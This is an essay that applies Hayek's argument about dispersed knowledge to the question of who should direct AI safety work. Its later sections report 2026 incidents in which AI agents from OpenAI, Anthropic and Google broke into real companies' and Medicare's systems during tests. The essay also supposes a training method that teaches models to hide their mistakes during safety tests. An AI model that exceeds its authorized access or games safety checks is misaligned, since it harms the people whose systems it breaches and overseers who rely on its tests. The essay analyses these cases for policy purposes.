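# Dispersed knowledge and the socialist calculation debate as an argument for decentralized AI safety strategy

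## The calculation debate and Hayek's claim about knowledge

The socialist calculation debate is a dispute in economics over whether an economy without markets for capital goods can allocate resources rationally. Capital goods are things people use to make other things, such as machines, raw materials, land and factory buildings. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920. Friedrich Hayek, a younger Austrian who taught at the London School of Economics in the 1930s and 1940s, turned it into an argument about knowledge. He argued that the facts needed for a good economic plan are spread among millions of people and that no central body can collect them, so the decisions should stay with the people who know those facts.

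Hayek's reasoning bears on any proposal to put one body in charge of a complicated activity, not only on socialism. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is such an activity. A government, a regulator, a dominant funder or the backers of a single research plan might try to decide which safety work gets done, by whom and with what money. How far Hayek's reasoning counts against such attempts depends on exactly what he claimed and how well the claim held up in the economics of planning, where he first made it.

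### Mises's argument

Mises wrote his article just after the First World War, when socialist revolution was a real possibility in central Europe. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, a history written from the Austrian side, Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) describe the article as a reply to Otto Neurath, who had run a central economic planning office in Munich and expected a socialist economy to manage without money. Marxists of the time promised that common ownership would make production rational and sharply increase output. Mises disputed that promise and did not address whether socialism was fair.

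In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) grants that a socialist state could have a market in consumer goods. The state hands out coupons for these goods, and people trade what they receive, so that one cigar might come to exchange for five cigarettes. Money can circulate, and the planners may even know exactly which goods people want most urgently. But they have no prices for coal, iron or machine tools, because the state owns all of these and never sells them. Boettke and colleagues summarize the core of the argument in three steps. Without private ownership of capital goods, there is no market for them. Without a market, no exchange ratios form that reflect how scarce each one is. Without those ratios, nobody can calculate which way of producing a thing costs least.

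A socialist community can decide without any arithmetic that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil, but it then has difficulty choosing the means. Mises gives the example of a proposed railway, which would use labour, iron, coal, building materials and machines, and would make transport cheaper for various goods. Without money prices, these quantities have no common unit, so nobody can add them up and compare the totals. Prices also reflect other people's valuations, since the price of iron depends on what everyone else would give for it. A builder who cannot make the line profitable learns that others have a better use for the iron. Boettke and colleagues add the example of platinum rails. They suppose that platinum is technically the better metal, so engineering alone does not rule it out, and the builder needs to know its price to reject it.

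A farmer living in isolation can choose between more pasture and more hunting by looking at the results. Mises thinks this method fails once production has many stages, as when someone must choose between harnessing a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. He writes that no single mind can survey all the possibilities without some system of computation.

He considers several methods the planners might use, including counting in hours of labour. Suppose one unit of a raw material takes an hour to extract. Product P takes eight hours of work and two units of the material, and product Q takes nine hours and one unit. Both come to ten hours, so labour accounting treats them as equally costly. Yet P uses twice as much of the material, and if the material is scarce, P costs society more. Labour accounting also needs a rate of exchange between skilled and unskilled work. In a market this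 rate comes from wages, but the planners would have to invent it.

A socialist state could also let its own branches trade with each other, with a coal syndicate selling to an iron syndicate. Mises answers that a genuine price forms only if each syndicate owns what it sells, in which case the workers of each industry have become its capitalists. Large companies can keep careful accounts for departments that never trade with outsiders because their accountants use prices from the market around the company. Managers of state railways and municipal waterworks in an otherwise capitalist country also use market prices, so these examples don't show that a socialist state could calculate without a market.

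Mises concedes two limits to his argument. First, if nothing in the economy changed, planners could keep using the last market prices indefinitely, so the whole difficulty lies in adjusting to change. Second, calculation in money leaves out whatever nobody trades. An investor calculating the profit from a waterworks can count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil only through lost tourist traffic. Mises regards such considerations as rational, and he thinks people can weigh them directly, because they value beauty and health for their own sake and need not trace that value back through stages of production.

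Mises's conclusion is stronger than his examples support. He calls socialism "the abolition of rational economy", yet he expects the socialist state to decide about the railway using vague estimates. Such estimates are worse than prices, but his argument from ownership to calculation can't establish how much worse, or whether some substitute for market prices could improve them.

### Lange, Lerner and the planning board

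*Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935), a volume of essays edited by Hayek, brought the article to English readers. Another contributor, the Italian economist Enrico Barone, had argued in 1908 that one could write down the equations for a planned economy, but that nobody could in practice solve them in advance. Oskar Lange, a young Polish economist and socialist who worked with the standard economic theory of his day, proposed a way to plan without solving them in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936). Abba Lerner developed much the same model in papers from the same years, and economists usually name it after both men.

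In the Lange–Lerner model, people spend their wages as they please and choose their own jobs, so real markets exist for consumer goods and labour. The state owns everything else. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of capital goods, which *Capitalism as socialism*, an account of the debate from the left, calls "accounting prices". Managers of state firms must take these prices as given, as a small firm takes the market price. They must also choose the combination of inputs that keeps average cost lowest and set the price of their product equal to its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

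The Board's opening prices can be guesses. If it prices steel too low, managers order more than the mills produce, the warehouses empty, and the Board raises the price. Managers who can make do with something else then do so, and the shortage ends. If it prices steel too high, unsold stocks pile up and the Board lowers the price. An essay in Mises Daily traces this trial-and-error procedure to the American economist Fred M. Taylor and complains that virtually all economists acclaimed the result.

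Lange agreed with Mises that planners need prices for capital goods, but he denied that such prices require private owners. His planning board needs to know only whether stocks of steel are rising or falling, not how steel is made or what every firm wants it for. He also claimed that incomes would be more equal under socialism, because nobody would live off capital. Monopoly and the business cycle would disappear, he argued, and planners could set long-term investment deliberately. He proposed a statue of Mises in the great hall of the planning board, in thanks for having forced socialists to face the problem.

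Austrian economists have tended to treat this as a surrender. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) stresses that socialists had once praised planning because it would do away with prices and competition, and that they were now bringing both back. This is a fair comment on the older Marxist doctrine, but the critics needed a further argument to show that the new scheme would fail.

### Hayek's answer

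In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that nobody has all the data economists had assumed when they posed the allocation problem. Knowledge of resources, techniques and preferences exists only as fragments, often contradictory ones, dispersed among separate people. If one person had all of it, finding the best allocation would be an exercise in logic, and the optimality conditions that Lange and Lerner relied on would be part of the solution.

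Hayek sees the dispute as one over who should plan. In his view, everyone who allocates resources plans, and competition is planning by many separate people. Whether central planning or competition works better depends on whether it is easier to give a central authority all the relevant scattered knowledge or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans to other people's. Hayek expects the answer to vary with the kind of knowledge involved.

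Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, although someone still has to choose the experts. His case rests on what he calls "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns his living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week. A foreman knows which machine stands idle and which worker could do a harder job. This knowledge isn't scientific, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could write a report. It also fits badly into statistics, because a planning office has to lump together items that differ in place and quality to compile figures, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

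That gives Hayek a reason to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but this man knows very little beyond his own surroundings, and almost anything that happens in the world could affect what he should do. Hayek uses the example of tin to argue that he needs to be told very little about events elsewhere.

Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of supply fails. At first only a handful of people know which has happened, but the price rises either way, because the firm with the new use bids for tin or the failed mine stops delivering. The managers of a cannery on another continent (the cannery is added here to fill in Hayek's outline) learn only that tin has become more expensive relative to the materials they could use instead. They do not need to know why, because the reason would not change what they should do. They do know, as nobody outside the cannery does, how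 much trouble it would be to pack part of their output in glass. They weigh that trouble against the new price and switch some of their lines.

The glassworks then gets more orders than usual. Its managers may never hear about tin, but they see that jars are selling fast, so they raise output or prices, and other buyers of glass start to economize. Meanwhile, traders who notice that tin has gone to the new use bring in supplies from elsewhere to fill the gap. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made out of any of them. Each person sees only a small part of the whole field, but Hayek explains that these parts overlap enough for the relevant information to get through. He compares the people to engineers who watch the hands of a few dials.

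Hayek does not claim that people adjust perfectly to price changes. He thinks it remarkable enough that they move in the right direction, and they do this less well where prices are rigid. He also grants that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably have reached the same solution.

Prices do several jobs here. They give the cannery's managers a common unit for comparing tin with glass, which was the job that concerned Mises. They convey that tin is scarce without conveying why. They also give the managers a motive to respond, because a cannery that goes on using tin as before loses money, and the year-end profit or loss shows whether the switch was a mistake. A ministry could supply the information without the motive. If it published a weekly bulletin on the scarcity of tin, the managers would know about the shortage but have no reason to act on it.

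The fact that knowledge is scattered is a weaker objection to Lange than it may seem, because in his scheme too the managers of the cannery and the glassworks make the local decisions, and the Board learns about scarcity from changes in stocks. Hayek's stronger objections concern what Lange takes for granted. Managers must set price equal to marginal cost, but in Boettke and colleagues' account of Hayek's reply, marginal cost is not known in advance. Someone has to find the cheapest method by trying things, usually under pressure from a rival who may find it first, and has to find it again when conditions change. Jacek Kochanowicz, in his 1990 introduction to Mises's article, also reports Hayek's worry that the Board would need an army of controllers to verify the managers' calculations, and that nothing in the model explained why managers would be honest or try hard.

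### Scattered, tacit and not yet discovered

People who cite Hayek often run together three different claims about knowledge. A planner faced with each of them would have a different problem.

The main claim in the 1945 essay is that knowledge is scattered among different people, and no one holds all of it. Taken alone, this is a problem of collection and speed, so better communications and more computing power should reduce it. Several recent writers argue on this basis that AI systems can now do the planner's work.

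Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words or data. Hayek came close to this idea in 1945, when he discussed what statistics leave out, and was more explicit in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). In the lecture, he observes that people could not list most of their useful skills in detail or report them to a government agency. Much of what they know is an ability to notice certain conditions when they meet them, so a faster questionnaire would not help a planner. The planner could still employ the people who have the skills and leave them room to use them, so tacit knowledge is a reason to delegate decisions but not, by itself, a reason to have markets.

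The Kiel lecture is mainly about knowledge that comes into being only through competition. Hayek defines competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. He thinks market competition, like a race or a poetry prize, would be pointless if the result were known beforehand. Competitors have to find out which goods are scarce, and even which things count as goods, and prices show them where it is worth searching. On this view, a planner who got complete and honest answers from everyone would still lack some of the facts, because those facts do not exist until rival firms have tried their different ideas on customers. Hayek was already moving toward this view in a 1946 lecture at Princeton (Hayek, 1948), where he complained that the theory of perfect competition assumes at the outset the state of affairs that competition tends to bring about.

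Boettke and colleagues read the discovery claim into all of Hayek's work. They say that the planner's task is impossible in principle, whatever the technology, because the relevant knowledge does not exist outside the market setting that generates it. This fits Hayek's 1968 lecture much better than his 1945 essay, where he writes about resources already known to some member of society and allows that an all-knowing mind could solve the problem. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, the economist Ulrich Witt (2013) divides Hayek's case for free markets into a claim about using dispersed knowledge and a claim about creating new knowledge through innovation. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

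The discovery claim is the most ambitious of the three and, as Hayek points out, the hardest to test. If we do not know in advance what there is to discover, we cannot measure how much of it competition has found. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and he thinks history clearly supports his claim. He also insists that competition be compared with methods people could actually use. He says we could produce more than the market does if one computer held all the knowledge that anyone has or could acquire, but we know of no way to put it there.

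Hayek also describes a drawback of the market's use of scattered knowledge. In an organization, everyone works toward a single ranking of aims, and only the managers' knowledge can shape the decisions. In a market order everyone's knowledge can count, but there is no common ranking, so the needs most people think important may not be met before those they think trivial. He regards demands to impose such a ranking as the essence of socialism. A reader who cares a great deal about one particular outcome may be less willing to do without a common ranking.

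### Who won

For about forty years most economists thought Lange had won the debate. Boettke and colleagues date this consensus to the late 1940s and give two reasons for it. Official figures, which later turned out to be badly wrong, seemed to show the Soviet economy doing well, and Paul Samuelson's standard textbook was still citing that success against the Austrians in 1989. Economists had also come to think of markets in terms of equilibrium, the settled state in which everyone's plans already fit together. Lange's rules hold by definition in that state, so economists overlooked the problem of how anyone reaches it.

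Don Lavoie, an American economist in the Austrian tradition, reopened the debate in 1985 with *Rivalry and Central Planning*. He argued that the two sides had talked past each other and that nobody had answered Mises's challenge. Then the communist governments of eastern Europe fell, and in 1990 the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner conceded in *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right. Heilbroner remembered Mises as saying that no planning board could gather enough information, which is closer to Hayek's 1945 argument than to Mises's own argument about pricing goods such as iron.

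The Soviet collapse is strong evidence against planning by command, but it is little evidence about whether Lange's scheme of trial prices would have worked, because Soviet planners never tried anything like it. It is also hard to tell from the record of a whole country's economy whether the shortages and waste arose because planners lacked knowledge or because managers had no reason to use the knowledge they had.

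More recently, critics have contested the Austrian account of the debate. Boettke and colleagues report that in 2020 Duncan Foley called Mises's argument primitive in view of what electronic computers would later do. Foley also thought the whole debate had missed what mattered about socialism, the social relations under which people work. Boettke and colleagues reply that Foley has mistaken a problem about how knowledge arises for a problem of computing prices. Their reply depends on the discovery claim and is much weaker if the problem is only that knowledge is scattered. They also describe the intermediate position of Geoffrey Hodgson, a British economist sympathetic to the left's aims. Hodgson counts Mises and Hayek's case against comprehensive planning among the great intellectual achievements of the twentieth century, but he does not accept their laissez-faire conclusion and wants the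 state to intervene in the economy at chosen points.

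## The argument applied to AI safety, premise by premise

Lange gave his planning board a few well-defined powers, chiefly setting the prices of capital goods. People who object to centralizing AI safety may be thinking of bodies with very different powers, and Hayek's reasoning counts against some of these bodies much more than others. Central direction, in which one body decides which safety work gets done, by whom and with what resources, can take at least four forms.

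### Four kinds of central direction

Suppose a government merges its country's frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, into one national project. The director decides which safety tests must come before each training run. Since the project employs most of the engineers who know how the models behave, a sensible director can leave many decisions to them. But the merger eliminates outside rivals who might think the tests are the wrong ones and build something different. Hayek's claim that competition produces knowledge nobody had beforehand is therefore a stronger objection to a single project than his claim that knowledge is scattered.

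A regulator leaves the developers separate but tells them what to do. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) describes a common proposal of this kind, in which the government creates standards for developing and deploying AI models, along with mechanisms to make developers comply. The scattered-knowledge claim counts against some standards more than others. It counts directly against a rule that every developer must remove a listed set of biology papers from its training data, because a developer would have to comply even if it knew that its model picks up the same facts elsewhere and that a filter on the model's answers works better. It counts much less against a rule that a released model must not give usable instructions for making nerve gas, because the developer chooses the method and the regulator needs to know only how to test the result.

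Suppose one foundation pays for most safety research outside the AI companies, and its staff reject every proposal on a technique they think unpromising. The foundation can't order researchers to drop the technique, and those who find money elsewhere can ignore the staff's opinion. But if there is no money elsewhere, the rejection works almost like a ban, which is one reason critics have compared grantmakers with Soviet planners.

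Finally, suppose that the leading laboratories and academics all come to believe that training AI systems to supervise other AI systems is the best hope, and put nearly all their effort into it. Each team can use its own knowledge freely in carrying out the plan, so scattered knowledge is hardly a problem. But few people are left to find out whether a different approach would have worked. Fashion could concentrate effort in this way without any central body, in which case an argument against planners would not apply.

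### The six steps

The alternative to all of these is a decentralized strategy, in which many actors choose their own safety work, under shared rules or none. A Hayekian argument for it needs six steps:

1. Good AI safety decisions need detailed knowledge of particular systems, of how people use them and of the people they affect.
2. Many separate people hold this knowledge, and nobody holds all of it.
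3. They cannot send it to a central body in time and intact.
4. Separate actors can coordinate well enough without a central body.
5. Their mistakes are survivable, and someone corrects them.
6. So a decentralized strategy does better than central direction.

This is a reconstruction, since Hayek was writing about an economy and the people who apply his argument to AI rarely set out every step. Jan Gogoll's *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper on why software companies fail to act on their ethical principles, breaks Hayek's original argument into five conditions, the last being that competition and property rights make decentralized planning feasible. Together they roughly cover premises 1 to 4, but none corresponds to premise 5. Hayek could assume mistakes were survivable, because a cannery that misjudges the tin market loses some money and tries something else. Anyone who applies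 the argument to dangerous technology has to defend that premise explicitly.

Gogoll also gives an example of scattered knowledge. A developer knows that a cache, a temporary store of data, keeps users' information for 72 hours after they delete it. A manager knows who the users are and how much a leak could harm them. Someone would need to know both things to judge whether the delay matters, but the developer may never raise it, because to an engineer it looks like an ordinary technical trade-off.

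Economists and their critics are already arguing about premise 3 for the economy as a whole. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* models powerful AI as turning local, tacit knowledge into something a centre can own and process, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* objects that Lange and many of his successors misread Hayek's argument as a simple point about transmission, as though a centre only needed to collect knowledge fast enough.

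### Why a poor planner does not prove a good alternative

Premises 1 to 3 make the case against the planner, and premises 4 and 5 make the case for the alternative. The conclusion compares the two, so it needs both sets of premises. A defender who proves only that a central body would decide badly has not ruled out that separate actors would do just as badly.

Suppose, for example, that engineers at one company discover that a certain training method teaches models to hide their mistakes during safety tests. The discovery depends on months of work with one model, and nobody in government learns of it in time. Premises 1 to 3 all hold, but engineers at a second company, who are about to adopt the same method, don't learn of it either. In Hayek's tin example, the price rises and users cut back on tin without knowing why it is scarce. No price changes when a training method turns out to be dangerous,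 so the second company adopts it.

Gogoll separates Hayek's "epistemic diagnosis", that socially relevant knowledge is dispersed and changes too quickly to centralize, from the "institutional claim" that prices coordinate people anyway. He accepts the diagnosis for ethically relevant knowledge inside software companies but denies that anything like the price system gathers that knowledge. His subject is narrower than AI safety, but if he is right, the same facts that support the case against the planner make premise 4 harder to defend.

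*Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note on economic theory, suggests that breaking up a planner's task may replace one agent facing an insoluble knowledge problem with a huge number of agents facing unbearable transaction costs, the costs of finding one another, bargaining and enforcing deals. It proposes looking for a trade-off between the two burdens, and allows that an incomplete set of markets might still do better than an under-informed planner. Which one does better would then depend on the case.

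*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) takes the same view of economic planning and sets out to compare centralized and polycentric planning on a common benchmark. Planners suffer from measurement error, lost local knowledge, strategic reporting, delay and political capture. Prices do not automatically account for public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them. Much safety research is a public good, because a company can read a rival's published findings for free. Premise 4 therefore needs some other means of coordinating AI safety work, such as publication, professional norms, shared rules or liability, and its defenders have to show that this works well enough without prices.

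### Who has applied Hayek to AI safety

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that people have used Hayek's critique for decades to object to all kinds of regulation. Very few have applied it to the question of who should direct AI safety work.

One of the most direct attempts to apply the argument is *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), an essay on a personal website about a February 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The department demanded that it remove its safety restrictions and allow military use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials ordinarily reserve for foreign adversaries. The essay argues that Anthropic's engineers know how the models fail and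 where misuse is likely, and that a blanket order cannot replace this knowledge, because a use can be legal and still technically reckless.

In this case, centralizing AI safety would have meant fewer safeguards, because the central authority was pressing for less caution. This contradicts the common assumption that centralization brings more safety and slower progress. But the essay moves too quickly from scattered knowledge to deference to the developer. Military officers know things about their own operations that Anthropic's engineers do not, so both sides held part of the knowledge a good decision required. The essay concedes that Hayek's argument is not enough. It draws on Marx for the worry that private firms may gather too much power over society, and it ends by favouring general public rules that prohibit the most dangerous uses and leave technical judgments to people with the expertise.

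Writers connected with the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, have argued for decentralization for longer. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann present a variety of options for reducing existential risks and deliberately avoid offering one coherent strategy. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a later book by the same three people, comes close to defending premise 4. It argues that civilization is already a superintelligence, because it combines the problem-solving abilities of people and institutions, and that it is aligned with human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. The chapter offers this as an alternative to a singleton, a single dominant AI system. But people harmed by someone else's AI system have not agreed to anything, so voluntary cooperation does not obviously protect them. *Gaming the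 Future*, Duettmann's (2024) updated version of the book, also warns that the spread of technology brings risks to the existence of civilization, which is hard to reconcile with treating every mistake as survivable.

Others apply Hayek to AI for different purposes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws on dispersed knowledge to predict that artificial general intelligence will take the form of an economy of many specialized agents. It doesn't address who should direct the work of making that economy safe. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, concludes that when AI agents act in markets on people's behalf, the knowledge problem moves into the relation between a person and the agent. Dean Ball cites Hayek in his proposal *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in Hyperdimensional he uses Hayek to describe large neural networks as spontaneous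 orders, meaning systems with order that nobody designed. The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to Hayek on how little anyone can foresee.

Decentralizing the AI systems themselves is a separate proposal that may weaken premise 5. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) discusses AI run by a decentralized autonomous organization, whose members vote with digital tokens under rules written into software. Hostile actors could acquire enough tokens to take control. The AI would also be difficult to shut down, and shutting a system down is one of the simplest ways to correct a mistake.

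### Dickinson's case for general law

*Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson's 2026 article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, makes the fullest recent legal argument of this kind. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should rarely write new statutes for new technologies because general law already covers most of the harm. By general law he chiefly means judge-made rules on negligence, defective products, contract and fraud.

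Dickinson argues that policymakers can now collect more and better information than ever before, but still cannot get the information they would need to write the best rules. He calls this AI's "knowledge-problem paradox." He thinks more advanced AI will not change this, because much of the missing information is tacit and some of it does not exist until a person has to choose. His example is insuring a house he had recently bought. He says that until he made his decision, neither he nor anyone else could have known how much fire insurance was right for him. Even a legislature with a perfect database could not have collected that information beforehand. This resembles Hayek's discovery claim, although the new knowledge in the insurance example comes from making a choice rather than from competition.

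Dickinson's main illustration is a law on self-driving cars. Legislators would first need scientific knowledge about cameras, radar, lidar, decision algorithms and machine learning. They would have trouble getting it, and the companies that supplied it would have an interest in the outcome. They would also need to know how people in different communities treat traffic norms, how much risk each person will tolerate, how each weighs convenience against safety, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. He considers this local knowledge unattainable even in principle.

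Dickinson is probably right that no legislature could learn everything on his list, but lawmakers would need all of it only for a rule that maximizes everyone's welfare. A rule can be worth having without doing that. Dickinson himself observes that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The officials who set the limit know nothing about a particular driver's skill, brakes or reasons for hurrying.

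Dickinson would have courts apply existing law instead of a special statute. The manufacturer would be liable for a defective product if flawed design or programming caused a crash, and ordinary negligence law would apply if a careless human driver did. The difficult cases are those where nobody can identify the fault, such as when a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there. He admits that even a detailed investigation, like the one after an Uber test vehicle killed someone in Arizona in 2018, may not establish what went wrong.

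For such cases he lists several options without choosing one. Courts could leave the loss where it falls and let private insurance cover it. They could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a type that normally happens only through carelessness, and make the defendant prove otherwise. They could adopt a test proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who performs the same task.

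Strict liability suits a Hayekian particularly well because courts need little knowledge to apply it. The judge has to establish that the car caused the injury but does not have to decide which sensor the manufacturer should have fitted. The manufacturer, which knows more about sensors, makes that decision and pays damages if it turns out badly. Liability thus guides the manufacturer's decision somewhat as the price of tin guides a cannery's.

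Dickinson adds two institutional arguments that do not come from Hayek. The first is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that bind it. He connects it to the knowledge problem because officials who lack knowledge ask the companies that have it. His example is California's 2018 consumer privacy act, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, using some language from lobbyists. The second is ossification, the tendency of agencies to accumulate so many procedures that they can no longer update their rules.

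He ends with four principles. Lawmakers should prefer general rules, admit how little they can know, let courts adapt the law case by case, and allow innovation until it demonstrably causes harm. This is decentralization under shared rules that the state's courts enforce. He says legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", so he leaves room for some new statutes.

Dickinson criticizes reformers for what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, the mistake of comparing an imperfect present with an unachievable ideal. His own proposal is equally open to this criticism, because real courts are slow, many victims cannot afford to sue, and judges and juries may understand a neural network no better than legislators do. A fair comparison would be between existing courts and regulators that could realistically be established.

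### Harms with no second case

Dickinson's main AI examples are defamation, liability for accidents and deceptive interfaces. In the first, ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. In the second, an autonomous truck mistakes stopped cars for scenery. In the third, a shop's website shows a countdown for a sale that has no deadline. In each case the loss is limited, a victim or a relative can usually go to court, and the next company can use the judgment as a guide. Dickinson wants the law to grow "one case, one controversy, and one insight at a time".

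That method needs a series of cases. Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills millions of people. A court could still ask whether the developer had been negligent, but no developer could pay for the deaths. If the disaster were large enough, there might be no court and no next case. Legislators would still know as little about models and pathogens as Dickinson says they do, so the objection to the planner would be as strong as before. The argument would fail at premise 5, because people could not survive and correct the mistake.

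One possible reply comes from Dickinson, who writes that policymakers have repeatedly imagined catastrophe when a new medium appeared, and that society adapted instead. But novels and comic books could not have killed millions of people, and an elevator accident is limited to one car, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might do far more damage in a single event. Some early elevator laws were silly, such as a New York law that barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Others required safety clutches and automatic doors, though, and Dickinson does not show that elevators would have been as safe without them.

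Dickinson's account of the printing press contains a better argument for acting early than he seems to notice. The English Crown began licensing printers because punishment after publication came too late to stop seditious pamphlets from circulating. Dickinson rightly treats this as censorship, because the pamphlets mainly threatened the Crown's own power. But the point about timing still holds for anything truly dangerous that people can copy freely. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the model later turns out to help people build weapons, a court order could not recover every copy.

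Someone who accepts this could keep Dickinson's approach for ordinary harms and allow rules set in advance for the few irreversible ones. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* comes close to this position by allowing the state to prohibit especially dangerous uses. A more committed decentralist could reply that smaller failures usually precede disasters, and that many separate developers would learn from these failures faster than one agency would. That may be true of AI, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from anything Hayek said about knowledge.

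The size of the danger does not make a central body better informed. A regulator who orders a precaution against engineered pathogens still has to know which models could help design one and whether the precaution works, and many of the people who know most about these questions work for the developers.

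## What local knowledge AI safety depends on, and whether a centre could gather it

Premise 2 holds that the knowledge needed for AI safety decisions is scattered among many people, and premise 3 holds that they cannot send it to a central body intact and in time. Premise 2 is easy to believe. Premise 3 is much stronger if the important knowledge is tacit than if it is merely secret. If an engineer could write down what she knows but is bound by a confidentiality agreement, a government can require her employer to disclose it. But if she has a skill she can't put into words, a legal duty to disclose it won't enable her to do so.

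### What engineers, testers, users and victims know

The people who train a model are usually the first to see it misbehave. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized activity by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI's August technical report covers the team's observation in one sentence, so the observation was easy to report. Judging whether it mattered was harder. Training presumably produces a lot of odd behaviour, and an engineer who has watched many runs may sense which oddities are worth stopping for without being able to state a rule. A government could use this tacit judgment only by employing the engineer or leaving the decision to her.

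Outside evaluators write down most of what they learn, and could easily share it if the client agreed. But the client also controls what they see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages, but what the OpenAI team saw in May fell outside those dates. This knowledge is secret, and a law that gave evaluators wider access could release it.

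Companies that use AI systems learn things that neither the developer nor a tester could easily foresee. iTnews' *HBF faces AI agent to members for first time* describes how HBF, an Australian health insurer, tried out an AI agent with its staff. Experienced employees said they did not need it. HBF then brought in newer recruits and saw where the agent was valuable. HBF was looking at usefulness, but a safety problem could stay hidden in the same way if experienced employees quietly corrected wrong answers that a recruit would pass on to a customer. A company could easily report such a finding, but a central body might not think to ask which employees had tried the agent.

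Victims have evidence from inside their own systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's technical postmortem gave detailed support for a claim about the agents' behaviour that OpenAI had only asserted. A victim can easily report such evidence, but may prefer to keep quiet about a recent break-in.

Sometimes the victim of a breach does not know about it. In late July Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three real companies during tests, and none of the three had noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had not noticed either until an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Before that review, nobody had this knowledge, so it was neither tacit nor secret. A duty to search its records might have revealed the breaches, but a duty to disclose would not have, since Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of none.

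### Three incidents of 2026

OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the observation in May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected system offline, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the outside company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the significance of the agents' activity was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

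The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July but did not connect it with Hugging Face's disclosure until the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible because Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

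In the second incident, on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of this only when OpenAI emailed it on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

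| Stage | Time it took | What held things up |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to a record by OpenAI's security team | Up to 54 days | The team found the case only in a later review of past runs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency |
| From the email to its first reader | About a day and a half | OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
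| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Nine days | The agency spent the first five confirming the flaw |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, mainly about how long the company had taken to notify anyone (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*).

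Google told the people directly affected, but not the public, that its Gemini model had gained access to three companies' systems in May. This happened during a test conducted by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that also tests models for other developers. Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google vice president as saying that the company made sure the three victims knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Google also notified authorities. Google saw no need for a public announcement because it believed the safeguards had worked. It confirmed the incident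 on 18 September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* had written about it.

### Scattered, but easy to send

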